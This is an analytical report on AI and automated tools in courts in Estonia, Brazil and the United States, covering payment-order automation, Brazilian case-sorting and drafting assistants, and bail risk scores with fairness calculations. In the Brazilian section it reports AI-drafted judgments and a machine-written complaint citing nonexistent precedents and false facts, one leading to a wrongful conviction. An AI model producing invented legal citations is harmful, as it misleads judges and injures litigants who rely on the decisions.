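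The department could not carry out this duty because creditors do not submit evidence and its staff are court officials who may not decide the merits of a case. According to minutes published by the Riigikogu (2026), Kõve told two parliamentary committees on 4 May 2026 that the payment order is a form of judging, but that the people who run the procedure are not allowed to judge.

In 2025 thousands of consumer credit claims went unprocessed because judges and the payment order department had agreed to set them aside for the time being, Kai Härmand said in ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*. Härmand, the judge who wrote the 2023 article on foreign judgments, heads the civil division of the Harju District Court, the country's busiest. In an ordinary case a judge can compare the facts with the evidence, but with these claims, Härmand said,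 "we're just creating more debtors". Lenders were giving loans to people who should not have had them.

Jonna Pechter of Bigbank, a lender, replied that the bank always checks borrowers but that customers used to be responsible for giving accurate information. Pechter conceded that other lenders pay out at once without any analysis. The point about timing is fair, since courts may now judge an old loan by stricter standards for what the lender should have verified. Judges also see only the loans that went wrong. Katri Tomson of FinanceEstonia, an association of financial companies, complained to the committees that the government had never compared the claims in court with the whole credit market. Härmand's observation is good evidence about the cases that reach the courts but weaker evidence about lenders in general.

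New payment order cases fell by 34.3% in 2025, to 31,120, reflecting the halt. The department also decided 58% fewer consumer credit claims than in 2023, which explains the decline in its output. Ordinary civil cases rose by 6.5%, to 37,538.

The payment order department received about 16,200 fewer cases than in 2024, while the ordinary civil courts received only about 2,300 more. So most of the missing claims had not become lawsuits by the end of the year. Some lenders may have been waiting for a new law, and others may have settled with the borrower or given up. A delay may not help the debtor, because interest on an unpaid loan can keep growing.

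Merle Laurimäe, who runs the debt collection company Julianus Inkasso, told the committees that the planned changes would affect 25,000 to 30,000 claims a year. If lenders filed all of these as ordinary lawsuits, new civil cases would rise by 67% to 80%. The district courts resolved only about 92 civil cases for every 100 they received in 2025, so they have no spare capacity for the extra cases. Automation had saved a great deal of work, partly by omitting a check that the Supreme Court now interprets the law as requiring.

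### The bill of 2026 and the lenders' objections

The government put its solution into bill 854 SE, which also reorganised the administration of the courts. Under the version the committees discussed in May 2026, a lender could use the payment order procedure to recover the principal of a consumer loan, plus interest or late interest at the rates set by law. To recover the interest, fees and collection costs agreed in the contract, the lender would have to file an ordinary lawsuit.

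Jüri Puust, a Swedbank lawyer who spoke for the banking association, put the statutory interest rate at 2.15% a year. The average rate on consumer loans from Estonian banks was 12.27% of the outstanding balance in March 2026, according to Martin Länts, who represented lenders in FinanceEstonia. On a balance of €2,000, a year's interest comes to about €245 at the average rate and €43 at the statutory rate. Late interest, which Kõve put at 11.5%, would cover part of that difference once the borrower had stopped paying. The law caps the total cost of consumer credit at 46.86% a year. Speakers at the meeting mixed up these rates until the lenders pointed out the confusion.

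Under Estonian law, a lender who broke the rules on responsible lending can still reclaim the principal with statutory interest but loses the higher contractual interest. If the ceiling limits claims in the quick procedure to that amount, the court does not need to check whether the lender broke the rules, and a program can again test all the conditions for the decision. Kõve called the ceiling a compromise and saw the complete exclusion of consumer credit as the alternative. Justice minister Liisa-Ly Pakosta defended it on moral grounds, arguing that a court should not use a simplified procedure, in the name of the state, to collect more than the rate the Riigikogu has set.

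Tomson objected that the ceiling treats every lender as if it had broken the rules. This is true of the amount, but the lender could still sue for the rest and prove that it had lent responsibly. Tomson's second, stronger objection is that a lender who wants the full sum might have to run two sets of proceedings over one contract, which would create work for the courts. The judges' association also feared that the consumer credit changes could add to the workload.

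Länts argued that borrowers would suffer too, because losing a lawsuit takes more of their time and money than a payment order does. The bill strengthens this argument because it raises court fees in civil cases by an average of 50%.

Puust thought that Estonia was running ahead of the EU Court of Justice and that no other member state had introduced such a ban. The banks preferred giving consumers more time to respond and a simpler form, an idea that Puust attributed to the University of Tartu study. That would help the many debtors who stay silent out of confusion, but the court would still have no evidence of how the lender had assessed the borrower, so the change could not satisfy the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling. Puust also warned that Estonian law puts home loans and consumer credit under the same rules, so the limit could apply to mortgages from decades ago.

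The lenders also objected to using AI for the check. The government wanted AI to help screen claims for irresponsible lending, and the bill would have let the minister set the criteria. Puust answered that only the Riigikogu can change the rules of court procedure, and that nobody had explained how the system would work or what it would do with borrowers' data. Siim Juks of the Estonian association of credit providers compared the whole bill to curing a toothache by amputating an arm. Juks did not think AI was mature enough to decide whether a loan was responsible. Juks added that court rulings on the question already ranged from one extreme to the other, and that there was no agreed method for assessing a borrower.

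If two judges disagree about the same loan file, there is no correct answer to test even an excellent AI system against, and whoever writes its instructions will settle a legal question that the courts have left open. It would be easier to defend a program that only reports what a file lacks, such as proof of income or a list of existing debts, and leaves a judge to decide what follows.

Juks preferred a credit register like those in Latvia and Lithuania. The Riigikogu has since passed a law to prepare one. The register will bring together a person's home loans, leases, consumer loans and express loans. It should help lenders refuse bad loans and may show a court what a lender could have known, but it won't help with loans already in dispute.

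The Riigikogu adopted bill 854 SE on 17 June 2026 by 56 votes to 8, according to its sitting record (Riigikogu, 2026). Its announcement described simpler handling of simple cases, the higher fees and the new court administration but did not mention payment orders, so it does not confirm that the committee stage left the ceiling on interest unchanged.

### Transcripts, checks and draft judgments

Estonian courts first used machine learning for clerical work. The justice ministry's 2022 statement listed two projects that used it, one to transcribe hearings and one to anonymise judgments. The transcription project became Salme, a speech recogniser with a reported accuracy of about 92%. Before a hearing, staff enter the participants' names so that Salme can match them to voices.

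Judges and politicians disagree about how useful a full transcript is. Estonian court minutes traditionally record only what the judge considers important, such as the parties' requests and the rulings on them. Anu Uritam, who heads the judges' association, told the committees in May 2026 that a transcript of one hearing can run to dozens of pages, which somebody then has to search for the few relevant lines. Mario Truu, chief judge of the Tartu Circuit Court, an appeal court, expected the same extra work there. Varro Vooglaid, a member of parliament, said a complete transcript would end disputes over what the minutes should include. Both sides may be right, because Salme saves typing in the lower court but can add reading on appeal. A good summary would remove much of the difficulty, and the justice ministry is considering one.

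Anonymisation has been less controversial. Krat made fewer errors as it learned. The ministry also used Texta's software to remove personal data from nearly 80,000 older decisions and then republished them.

In a pilot project, software scans crime reports and identifies the people involved, the place, the stolen or damaged property and the size of the loss. The project also lets users search justice databases in everyday language, for example to find the average size of a civil claim in a given year.

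*Towards fully digital courts with AI*, by Margit Lauri, an adviser in the ministry's courts division, describes software the ministry is considering in addition to transcription, translation and the AI assistant in the digital case file. The software would check documents before they reach a judge. In consumer credit cases it would look at responsible lending, and in child support cases it would collect missing information. The child support check resembles a helpful form. The credit check could amount to a decision on the merits if the software could reject a claim. If it instead listed gaps for the lender to fill or dispute, the decision would remain with the court.

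The next step on Lauri's list is drafting, including hearing summaries and first drafts of judgments, so that judges can concentrate on legal reasoning. The last is estimating how likely a case is to succeed, as guidance for citizens. These estimates could spare people hopeless lawsuits, but they could also discourage someone with a good, unusual claim if the software relies on ordinary past cases.

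Estonia's court development plan for 2024–2030 schedules most of these ideas in phases and aims for paperless courts by the end of the period. In the first phase, AI is to take over routine tasks such as translation, transcription, anonymisation and document handling, and to help with drafting and with calculating fees, claims and legal aid. In the second, it is to manage simpler procedures, monitor cases, analyse evidence, summarise files and draft decisions, especially in standard cases. Judges keep final responsibility throughout.

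Deciding what counts as a standard case will be the difficult part. Kõve's 2020 remark concerned standard matters that leave the court no discretion, and a small consumer loan with an undisputed balance seemed to be one. The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling then added a question about the lender's conduct that requires judgment in every case. Unlike the payment order software, a language model could discuss that question in a draft if the lender's documents were in the file.

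Litigants' use of AI may force the courts to adopt it sooner. Ivo Pilving, who heads the administrative chamber of the Supreme Court, told the committees that the court had that day received an appeal from people fined for a machine-written complaint that cited nonexistent scholarly works. Pilving argued that if litigants flood the courts with such documents, judges will need comparable tools. Pilving would accept automated decisions only where the machine can give reasons and the people affected get a hearing, and thought the technology was not yet good enough for many decisions.

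## Case sorting and drafting assistants in Brazil

Brazil's courts adopted AI mainly to cope with their caseload. They had 80.6 million pending cases at the end of 2024, or about 4,300 per judge, according to the CNJ's annual statistical report, *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). The European average in the same report is 145 per judge.

Brazil has more new court cases per inhabitant than Europe and fewer judges to decide them. It receives 18.6 new cases a year for every 100 inhabitants, compared with 4.4 in Europe, and has 9 judges for every 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 18. As a result, each Brazilian judge receives 2,103 new cases a year, roughly eight times the 249 a European judge receives. Countries count cases differently, so these ratios are approximate.

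Brazilian judges closed an average of 2,389 cases each in 2024, or nine or ten per working day. That is more than three times the 744 per judge that the Shenzhen court reported for 2025. Judges have to decide most cases because few settle; Ferrari, in *Brazilian Choices in Regulating Generative AI*, puts the settlement rate below 8%. Judges keep up this pace with the help of about 15 court staff each, including clerks who write many of the drafts that judges sign.

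The caseload is also repetitive. Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, a newspaper column on the courts, notes that the state is still one of the main litigants, especially in tax collection and social security. When a government agency applies a disputed rule to everyone, thousands of people may sue over the same question. Software that detects the shared question can save the courts from working through it separately in each case.

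### Grouping similar appeals

Sorting software first turns each document into numbers. If the file is a scan, a program converts the image into text. A simple method then counts the words and gives more weight to the rare ones:

weight = (times the word appears in the document) × log(number of documents ÷ number of documents that contain the word).

The word "appeal" appears in every appeal, so its weight is log(1) = 0. A word that appears in one file in a hundred has a high weight. Newer programs use a language model to produce the numbers, so they can match passages that express the same idea in different words.

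Each appeal is now a list of numbers, and the software can compare any two lists, a and b, with the formula

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in a. With the weights above, the result lies between 0, for texts that share no weighted words, and 1, for texts that use them in the same proportions. Suppose that the weights for "pension", "widow" and "overdraft" are (3, 2, 0) in one appeal, (2, 2, 0) in another and (0, 1, 4) in a third. The first two have a similarity of 0.98, while the first and third have only 0.13. Software with a threshold of 0.9 would group the two pension cases and leave out the bank case.

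Petitions with similar wording can raise different legal questions. Lawyers reuse templates, so two petitions can match almost word for word and differ only in the one fact that matters, such as whether a widow has remarried.

The Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional matters, has used this kind of software since 2019. Its ATHOS system examines appeals before the court assigns them to a judge and looks for candidates for the "repetitive appeals" procedure. In that procedure, the court rules on a few representative appeals while similar ones are on hold, and the ruling settles the question for all of them. ATHOS also flags cases that may overturn a precedent, as well as groups of cases that most need a single ruling because judges have taken conflicting positions.

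ATHOS proposes which appeals belong together, and the justices then decide the legal question themselves, so it does not pull judges towards an average outcome as the Chinese searches for similar cases do. The software does not influence their answer, but it does affect who is bound by it. If the court held 10,000 appeals and 3% were in the wrong group, 300 people would wait for a ruling on a question they had not raised. Missing an appeal does less harm, because the appeal then goes to a judge in the ordinary way.

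The Supreme Federal Court, which handles constitutional matters, uses a system called VICTOR to analyse the documents in an appeal. This helps court officials check whether the appeal meets the constitutional conditions for admission, one of which is that the question must matter beyond the parties to the case.

Sócrates, also at the Superior Court of Justice, is the tool most closely involved in judges' decisions. It draws on 300,000 resolved cases to group similar appeals so that the court can decide them together, and it searches for judgments that could serve as precedents. Ricardo Villas, one of the court's justices, wants it to eventually draft decisions based on earlier ones, with a person reviewing each draft.

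Sócrates is meant to cut the time needed to issue an appellate judgment by 25%. If it did, and nothing else held the court up, the court could issue a third more judgments in the same time (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports no measured time saving or accuracy rate for Sócrates, ATHOS or VICTOR.

### Codex and the CNJ's survey

Tools like these need text in a standard form, which is hard to supply when dozens of courts run their own systems. The state court of Rondônia and the CNJ built a shared store called Codex, which collects the contents of case files from courts across the country. The CNJ made it the mandatory tool for extracting court data in March 2022. By March 2026 it held more than 386 million lawsuits, most of which must be closed, and new decisions could reach it in less than two hours. Developers can connect it to AI systems, and a tool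 trained on text from many courts is less likely to reproduce one court's template wording as if it were law.

Few developers use Codex so far. The CNJ's *Mapeamento de Projetos e Iniciativas de Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025), its newest survey of AI tools, found 157 projects in 43 courts, and only 29 of them drew on Codex. The courts developed 99 of the projects without outside partners, and the CNJ had evaluated only two, both of which it accepted into its national portfolio. Many courts have therefore probably built their own version of the same summariser. China's smart courts similarly started with local systems that later proved hard to connect.

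The data are from 6 to 18 November 2025, according to a companion report, the CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025). The count of 178 initiatives comes from the previous edition, the CNJ's *Pesquisa Inteligência Artificial no Judiciário 2024* (2025). Courts are still starting AI projects, although the new total is smaller. Of the 157 projects, 128 had started in 2024 or 2025, and courts had abandoned only one, which the Rio de Janeiro court folded into a larger system. All 157 belong to state, federal or labour courts, so the list apparently leaves out the tools of the two top courts.

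The newer survey shows a shift from predictive tools towards generative AI. Of the 157 projects, 82 generate text, 57 are predictive or analytical and 17 do both. Summarising documents is the most common task, with 69 projects, followed by classifying documents or cases (59) and writing drafts (56). Only 24 projects group similar cases.

Speeding up cases was a main goal of 105 projects, and improving the quality of decisions was a goal of 51. Only 32 had performance measures that staff checked regularly, and 48 had no formal measures. Thirteen had published a performance report. For most of these tools, therefore, the public has no way to find out whether they save time or how often they make mistakes.

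### Drafting with APOIA, ASSIS and STJ Logos

A Brazilian judgment normally has three parts: a report on the claims and the history of the case, the reasons, and the ruling. Drafting tools can help with all three, but the report is the safest place to start because it mostly summarises the file. Even so, if the summary leaves out one of the defendant's arguments, the judge may never answer it.

Judges and clerks open APOIA through the judiciary's national digital platform and give it case documents and an instruction, such as a request for a summary. They can save instructions that work well to a shared "prompt bank" for colleagues in other courts. This spreads good practice quickly but could spread badly worded instructions just as easily.

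ASSIS, the Rio de Janeiro system that imitates a judge's past decisions, uses models based on GPT-4. Judges can also ask it questions about the documents in a case. The system keeps a record of its use for audits, and the court's data are not used to train AI models.

Imitating a judge's style leaves the judge less to rewrite. It also favours consistency with that judge's own past rulings, instead of with what most judges do, as in the Chinese systems. A litigant with a routine claim can therefore expect the same treatment as the last person with that claim before the same judge. But if a higher court has since changed the law, the old rulings are a bad model. Judges may also find errors harder to notice in text that sounds like their own writing.

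The Superior Court of Justice launched STJ Logos inside its case management system in February 2025. The tool drafts reports and assesses whether appeals are admissible. Assessing admissibility is more sensitive than drafting the report, because an inadmissible appeal ends without a ruling on its merits. The court says the tool only supports judges, who remain fully responsible for the decision and its reasoning.

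The labour courts have their own assistant, ChatJT, which can search all labour court decisions and read the files of pending cases. Ferrari argues that this access makes invented answers less common than with a general chatbot. Between its launch in March 2025 and November 2025, ChatJT registered more than 26,000 users and more than a million conversations. That is about 38 conversations per user, or around five a month, although Ferrari calls the adoption remarkably strong. Some users probably rely on it every day, while many have only tried it.

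Under CNJ Resolution 615/2025, judges and staff must take a course before they use language models in their work, and the judge remains responsible for the result. Ferrari, a federal judge with 13 years on the bench, uses generative AI for grammar, restructuring text and occasional brainstorming. Checking a full draft takes more effort than checking these uses, because the judge has to compare the summary with the file to see whether it is complete and confirm that each precedent exists and supports the point. A judge who must decide nine cases a day has an incentive to skip these checks.

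Most of this drafting concerns civil cases. The CNJ has discouraged AI in criminal adjudication since 2020, partly because of an American dispute over a risk score. Federal judges told the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice that AI's minor role in criminal cases was deliberate. Courts in Rondônia and Rio Grande do Norte have explored software that would learn sentencing from past cases, as in Jiangsu, but neither system is in use.

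### Invented precedents and 969 decisions in a month

In 2024 a judge in Brazil signed a judgment that a clerk had produced with ChatGPT without telling the judge. The draft contained false facts and nonexistent precedents. The judge relied on them, and according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, this led to the defendant's wrongful conviction.

Someone then filed a complaint with the inspectorate of the federal courts in the First Region. The inspectorate shelved the matter because it saw no disciplinary offence by the judge or the clerk. The CNJ disagreed and decided the case needed an investigation, to correct the situation and to prevent others like it. The outcome of the final review is confidential, so other judges cannot learn from it what the judge should have done.

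Judges who sign clerks' drafts ordinarily trust the clerk to have read the precedents, and this judge did not know that nobody had. A simple program could catch citations to nonexistent cases by looking up each case number in a court database such as Codex, which already holds hundreds of millions of cases. It would be much harder to catch a real precedent that the draft misdescribes, because a person, or at least a second AI system, would have to compare the precedent with the draft.

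The other failure involved many more decisions. One judge's output had reportedly risen from about 80 decisions a month to 969 in August 2024, and the Office of the General Inspector of Justice began to investigate the following year. The inspectors suspected improper use of AI. They found that the judge had issued decisions without proper reasoning, left evidence unanalysed and cited nonexistent precedents, which they said created legal uncertainty.

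The judge's 969 decisions in August 2024 average 44 for each of the month's 22 working days. In an eight-hour day, that is one every 11 minutes, including time to read the file. The judge had previously decided fewer than four cases a day, well below the national average of nine. Because productivity counts towards promotion, this may have created pressure to catch up.

A judge can properly issue hundreds of nearly identical decisions after a binding ruling settles a question, so a high total does not prove carelessness. The jump in volume stood out, but the problem was the quality of the decisions. If the same judge had gone from 80 decisions to 120, with the same invented precedents, the inspectors might never have investigated.

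### Has the backlog shrunk?

Generative AI also makes lawsuits easier to write. If a lawyer can produce a petition in minutes, smaller and weaker claims become worth filing. Judges then need faster tools to keep up, and quicker judgments make suing more attractive. As a result, the courts could decide far more cases every year and still have just as many waiting.

Brazil's courts received about 40.7 million new cases in 2025, 61% more than in 2009, while the number of judges rose by only 18%, according to Campos. Most of this growth came before generative AI. New cases grew by an average of about 3% a year over the whole period, and by about 3% from 2024 to 2025. They grew faster in 2024, by 6.7% overall and 14.5% in the labour courts, but one fast year is weak evidence of an AI effect, and these totals do not separate petitions that lawyers wrote with AI from the rest.

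The courts are already preparing to use AI to track abusive lawsuits. In 2024 the CNJ issued guidance to judges on abusive litigation, meaning reckless or unfounded lawsuits and claims that a lawyer has split into several. The CNJ (2025) is developing a system called Atalaia to map and classify such cases and predict trends. In June 2026 Edson Fachin, who heads both the Supreme Federal Court and the CNJ, defended AI as a way to identify procedural abuse without replacing judges, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026).

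A filter for abusive lawsuits would need to distinguish invented claims from legitimate ones that look alike. A thousand nearly identical petitions may come from a lawyer who invents claims, or from a thousand pensioners whom the same agency underpaid. ATHOS would identify the similarity so that the court could settle the shared question once, whereas an abuse filter could flag the same petitions as suspicious.

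The backlog itself has shrunk. The change in a year is

change in backlog = new cases + reopened cases − closed cases.

In 2024 courts received 39.4 million new cases and closed 44.8 million, and the backlog fell by 3.5 million, the largest fall on record. These figures imply about 1.9 million reopened cases, close to the 1.7 million that the CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2024* (2024) reports for 2023. By June 2026 Fachin was citing 75 million pending cases, down from about 84 million at the end of 2023.

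Most of this decline came from closing tax collection suits, not from AI. Under measures that the Supreme Federal Court and the CNJ adopted, courts closed about 13 million of these suits, and the number still pending fell from 26.9 million to 17.8 million. That drop of 9.1 million is about as large as the fall in the whole backlog. The dates don't match exactly, but without the tax suits, both backlog totals are about 57 million cases.

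The timing gives little reason to credit AI either. The number of cases closed rose by 19.9% in 2024, before STJ Logos or ChatJT existed and before 67 of the 157 surveyed projects had begun. AI may still have helped, because keeping the other 57 million cases level while filings grow is an achievement. But judges were already closing more cases each year. In 2023 they each resolved an average of 8.6 per working day, and the number closed per judge had risen by 6.8%.

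More recent results are good but no easier to interpret. Brazilian courts decided more cases in 2025 than they received (Nogueira, 2026, *Judiciário brasileiro alcança recorde de produtividade em 2025*). Among the cases that count towards its national target, the CNJ (2026) counted 30.8 million decided and 29.9 million received. The Rio de Janeiro court, which uses ASSIS, closed about 123 cases for every 100 new ones in the first half of 2026 (Corrêa, 2026, *Justiça do Rio julgou mais de 1 milhão de processos*), well above the national figure of 114 for 2024. But closing old tax suits would also raise that ratio, and it covers the whole court, not just the judges who use ASSIS. The labour courts also decided more cases than they received, but their backlog was still high in December 2026 (Nogueira, 2026, *Justiça do Trabalho julga mais ações do que recebe*).

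Faster lower courts can also shift the backlog to higher courts, because more judgments can mean more appeals. In 2024 the backlog fell in every branch of the judiciary except the superior courts, where new cases rose by 13% and pending cases by 6.4%, even though one of those courts had been using ATHOS for five years. The Superior Court of Justice did better in 2025, when it decided 525,181 cases and received 501,039.

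Rio's court could test ASSIS fairly easily if some judges started using it later than others. It could compare how many cases each group closed before and after, leaving out the tax suits. It would also need to count how many judgments a higher court overturned, because the 969 decisions would have looked like a success in a count of closed cases alone.

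## Risk scores in American bail and sentencing decisions

Risk scores are easier to test than Brazil's drafting assistants because they predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a released defendant returns to court. Researchers have therefore studied these scores, and the judges who see them, unusually closely.

American courts use risk scores heavily at bail hearings, which take place within a few days of an arrest. The judge can keep the defendant in jail until trial, release them on conditions such as a cash bond, a curfew or electronic monitoring, or release them on a promise to return. According to Esthappan's *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), nearly five million people go through these hearings each year, all of them still legally innocent. Court staff most often told Esthappan that a hearing takes five minutes, and some take 30 seconds.

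### One defendant on the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a widely used bail tool owned by the philanthropic organisation Arnold Ventures, which makes the formula public. It uses nine facts about a defendant to predict whether they will miss a hearing, be arrested again, or be arrested for violence before trial. Its developers built it on about 750,000 past cases and checked it on another 500,000, according to the *PSA Research Summary* (2021) by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, a project that helps courts use the tool.

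The developers seem to have estimated the weights with logistic regression, which finds how much each fact multiplies the odds of an event. They then rounded the results to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges.

Suppose that police arrest a 30-year-old for shoplifting. The defendant is already awaiting trial on another charge, has one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor crime) that brought no jail time, and missed one hearing last year. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for the failure-to-appear scale:

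| Fact | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of the arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 4 |

The total then converts to a scale from 1 to 6. A total of 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3, 3 or 4 becomes 4, 5 or 6 becomes 5, and 7 becomes 6. The defendant scores 4.

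On the new-arrest scale, the pending charge adds 3 points, and the misdemeanour and the missed hearing add 1 each. The total of 5 also converts to a score of 4. A defendant aged 22 or younger would get 2 more points and a score of 5. On the new-violence scale, the pending charge and the conviction add 2 points in total, below the 4 needed for a "violence flag".

An unproven pending charge therefore adds more points on the new-arrest scale than three or more violent convictions, which add 2. It would be indefensible to punish people this way, but the weighting can still predict new arrests correctly if people with open cases were rearrested more often in the old records.

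The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* gives a defendant who scores 4 on both the failure-to-appear and new-arrest scales a 73% chance of appearing in court and a 68% chance of staying free of arrest. Even at the highest failure-to-appear score, 65% appear. These percentages probably come from the places where the developers built and checked the tool. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains that a court cannot know its own rates until it has used the PSA for a while.

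The PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. Each court system decides how to act on the scores, usually with a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. The table compares the grid from Calaveras, a rural county in California, with New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) and the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* (undated).

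| Place | Level for a defendant with two 4s | Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | 1, the lowest of three | Court date reminders and the conditions that the law always requires |
| New Jersey | Monitoring level 2 | One phone call and one meeting a month |
| New Orleans | Risk level 4 of 5 | Two phone calls and two meetings a month |

All three places use the same formula, but the defendant gets reminders in one and four contacts a month in another. Local officials chose the grids, and statistical work on the PSA cannot determine which one is right.

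Small rules about the records also affect the score. Under the Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), staff do not count a missed hearing if the court withdrew its warrant on the same day or if the defendant was in jail at the time. Without the missed hearing, the shoplifting defendant would score 3 on both scales, and New Jersey would no longer recommend the monthly meeting. Staff may use only official records, not interviews, so a defendant who missed a hearing because of a night shift gets the same 2 points as one who deliberately fled.

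Under the manual, staff use the defendant's age at the latest arrest, even when that arrest is on a warrant in the same case. Someone who was 22 at the first arrest, missed a hearing and was 23 when arrested again loses 2 points for age and gains 1 for the missed hearing. Their new-arrest total therefore falls by 1, although their failure-to-appear score rises.

The PSA largely ignores how serious the charge is. A 25-year-old with no record who is charged with murder scores 1 on both scales and gets no violence flag, because a violent charge adds only 2 points toward the flag. New Jersey addresses this with fixed rules. A charge of murder or of possessing a machine gun leads to "No Release Recommended" whatever the scores, and a charge of carrying a handgun without a permit usually raises the recommendation by one level. Much of what a New Jersey judge sees as the tool's recommendation therefore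 comes from legal policy applied after the scores are calculated.

### COMPAS and scores at sentencing

A defence lawyer can recalculate a PSA score by hand and notice if staff counted a conviction twice. Lawyers cannot do this with COMPAS, a commercial tool sold by Equivant (formerly Northpointe), because the formula is proprietary and the company publishes little about it. A defendant could correct a wrong fact but could not know how much the correction should change the score.

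The COMPAS formula may be simple. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum, much like the PSA. If those researchers are right, commercial secrecy is what keeps people from checking a score, and publishing the weights would let anyone do so. Most tools in use are of this older statistical kind. The only working system based on modern machine learning that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was at Pennsylvania's parole board, which decides on early release from prison.

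Courts also use risk scores at sentencing. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores. Unlike a judge deciding bail, a sentencing judge also has to weigh how much punishment the crime deserves and whether a lighter sentence would fail to deter others, so a low score alone cannot determine the sentence. In 2003, Virginia introduced an instrument with a narrower purpose, which was to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could divert from prison.

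These tools predict better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was later rearrested had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. One review of six bail instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Larger studies of sentencing tools found values from 0.57 to 0.75.

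The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool could rank everyone perfectly while assigning a 60% risk to people whose real risk is 20%. Few studies check whether the percentages are accurate, although a judge who reads "68% likely to stay arrest-free" needs that number to be right.

### Where courts use the scores in 2026

Only twelve American jurisdictions had a bail risk tool at the turn of the century. Esthappan cites a 2022 count in which eleven states used one statewide and 228 counties in other states also used one.

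The PSA is still spreading. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA* lists four whole states (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere, from Los Angeles County, with 10 million people, to Harding County in New Mexico, with 657. Three counties in California, North Carolina and South Dakota adopted it in 2026. Thirty of the 148 are in New Mexico, where nearly every county has adopted the tool since 2017.

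It is harder to tell where courts have stopped using the tools, because the list shows when a place adopted the PSA but not whether it still uses it. Most documented changes are from one tool to another. Spokane County in Washington State dropped its custom tool in 2019 and turned to the PSA, The Spokesman-Review reported. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* marks several counties that switched between the state's four tools. In a 2024 survey, eleven North Carolina counties named the tool they used. UNC Criminal Justice Innovation Lab's *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina* counts six with the PSA, four with a tool from Virginia and one with its own.

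Opponents of risk scores have affected the debate more than the number of courts that use them. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted risk tools, came out against them in 2020. The Utah Courts (2021) put the institute's arguments and an open letter replying to them on the agenda of their annual review of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and Utah is still listed as a user.

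A court can also keep a tool that its judges have stopped using. In Kentucky, one of the earliest states to adopt the PSA, judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply and then fell just as sharply when administrators lost interest, according to a 2018 study that Esthappan cites. A map of adoptions would not show that decline.

### Two kinds of fairness

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica into COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida, began the public argument over risk scores. Its stronger evidence came from comparing several thousand scores with later arrests. The article also showed photographs of pairs of defendants, such as Bernard Parker, whom COMPAS had rated high risk, and Dylan Fugett, rated low risk. A single pair proves little, since any tool with an AUC of 0.7 will misjudge some defendants.

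Among people who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23.5% of the white defendants. Northpointe replied that the scores were fair because a high score meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Both sides could be right about the numbers, because the first comparison measured how many people who were not rearrested had been labelled higher risk, while Northpointe's measured how many people with high scores were rearrested.

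Four quantities are enough to see why:

- p is the base rate, the share of a group that police arrest again.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people labelled high risk whom police do arrest again.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of those arrested again whom the tool had labelled low risk.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of those not arrested again whom the tool had labelled high risk.

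Take a group of N people. Police arrest pN of them again, and the tool had correctly labelled pN(1−FNR) of these as high risk. If a share PPV of all high-risk labels is correct, then for every correct label there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. The number of wrong labels is therefore pN(1−FNR)(1−PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1−p)N people whom police did not arrest again gives

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

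Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rate is 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 0.40 | 120 ÷ 700 = 0.17 |

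People who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk in one group as in the other, although 60% of high-risk labels are correct in both. This can happen even if the formula does not include race. When the groups reoffend at different rates, even an honest developer cannot build an imperfect tool that equalises the share of high-risk labels that are correct, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high-risk and the share of reoffenders labelled low-risk.

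A court can choose which inequality to accept. It could raise the threshold for the first group until its false positive rate was also 0.17. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would then miss 74% of the people in that group who are arrested again, instead of 40%. If a better tool kept the first group's miss rate at 40% and cut its false positive rate to 0.17, a high-risk label would be right 78% of the time in that group and 60% in the second. The label's meaning would depend on the defendant's race, which was Northpointe's objection.

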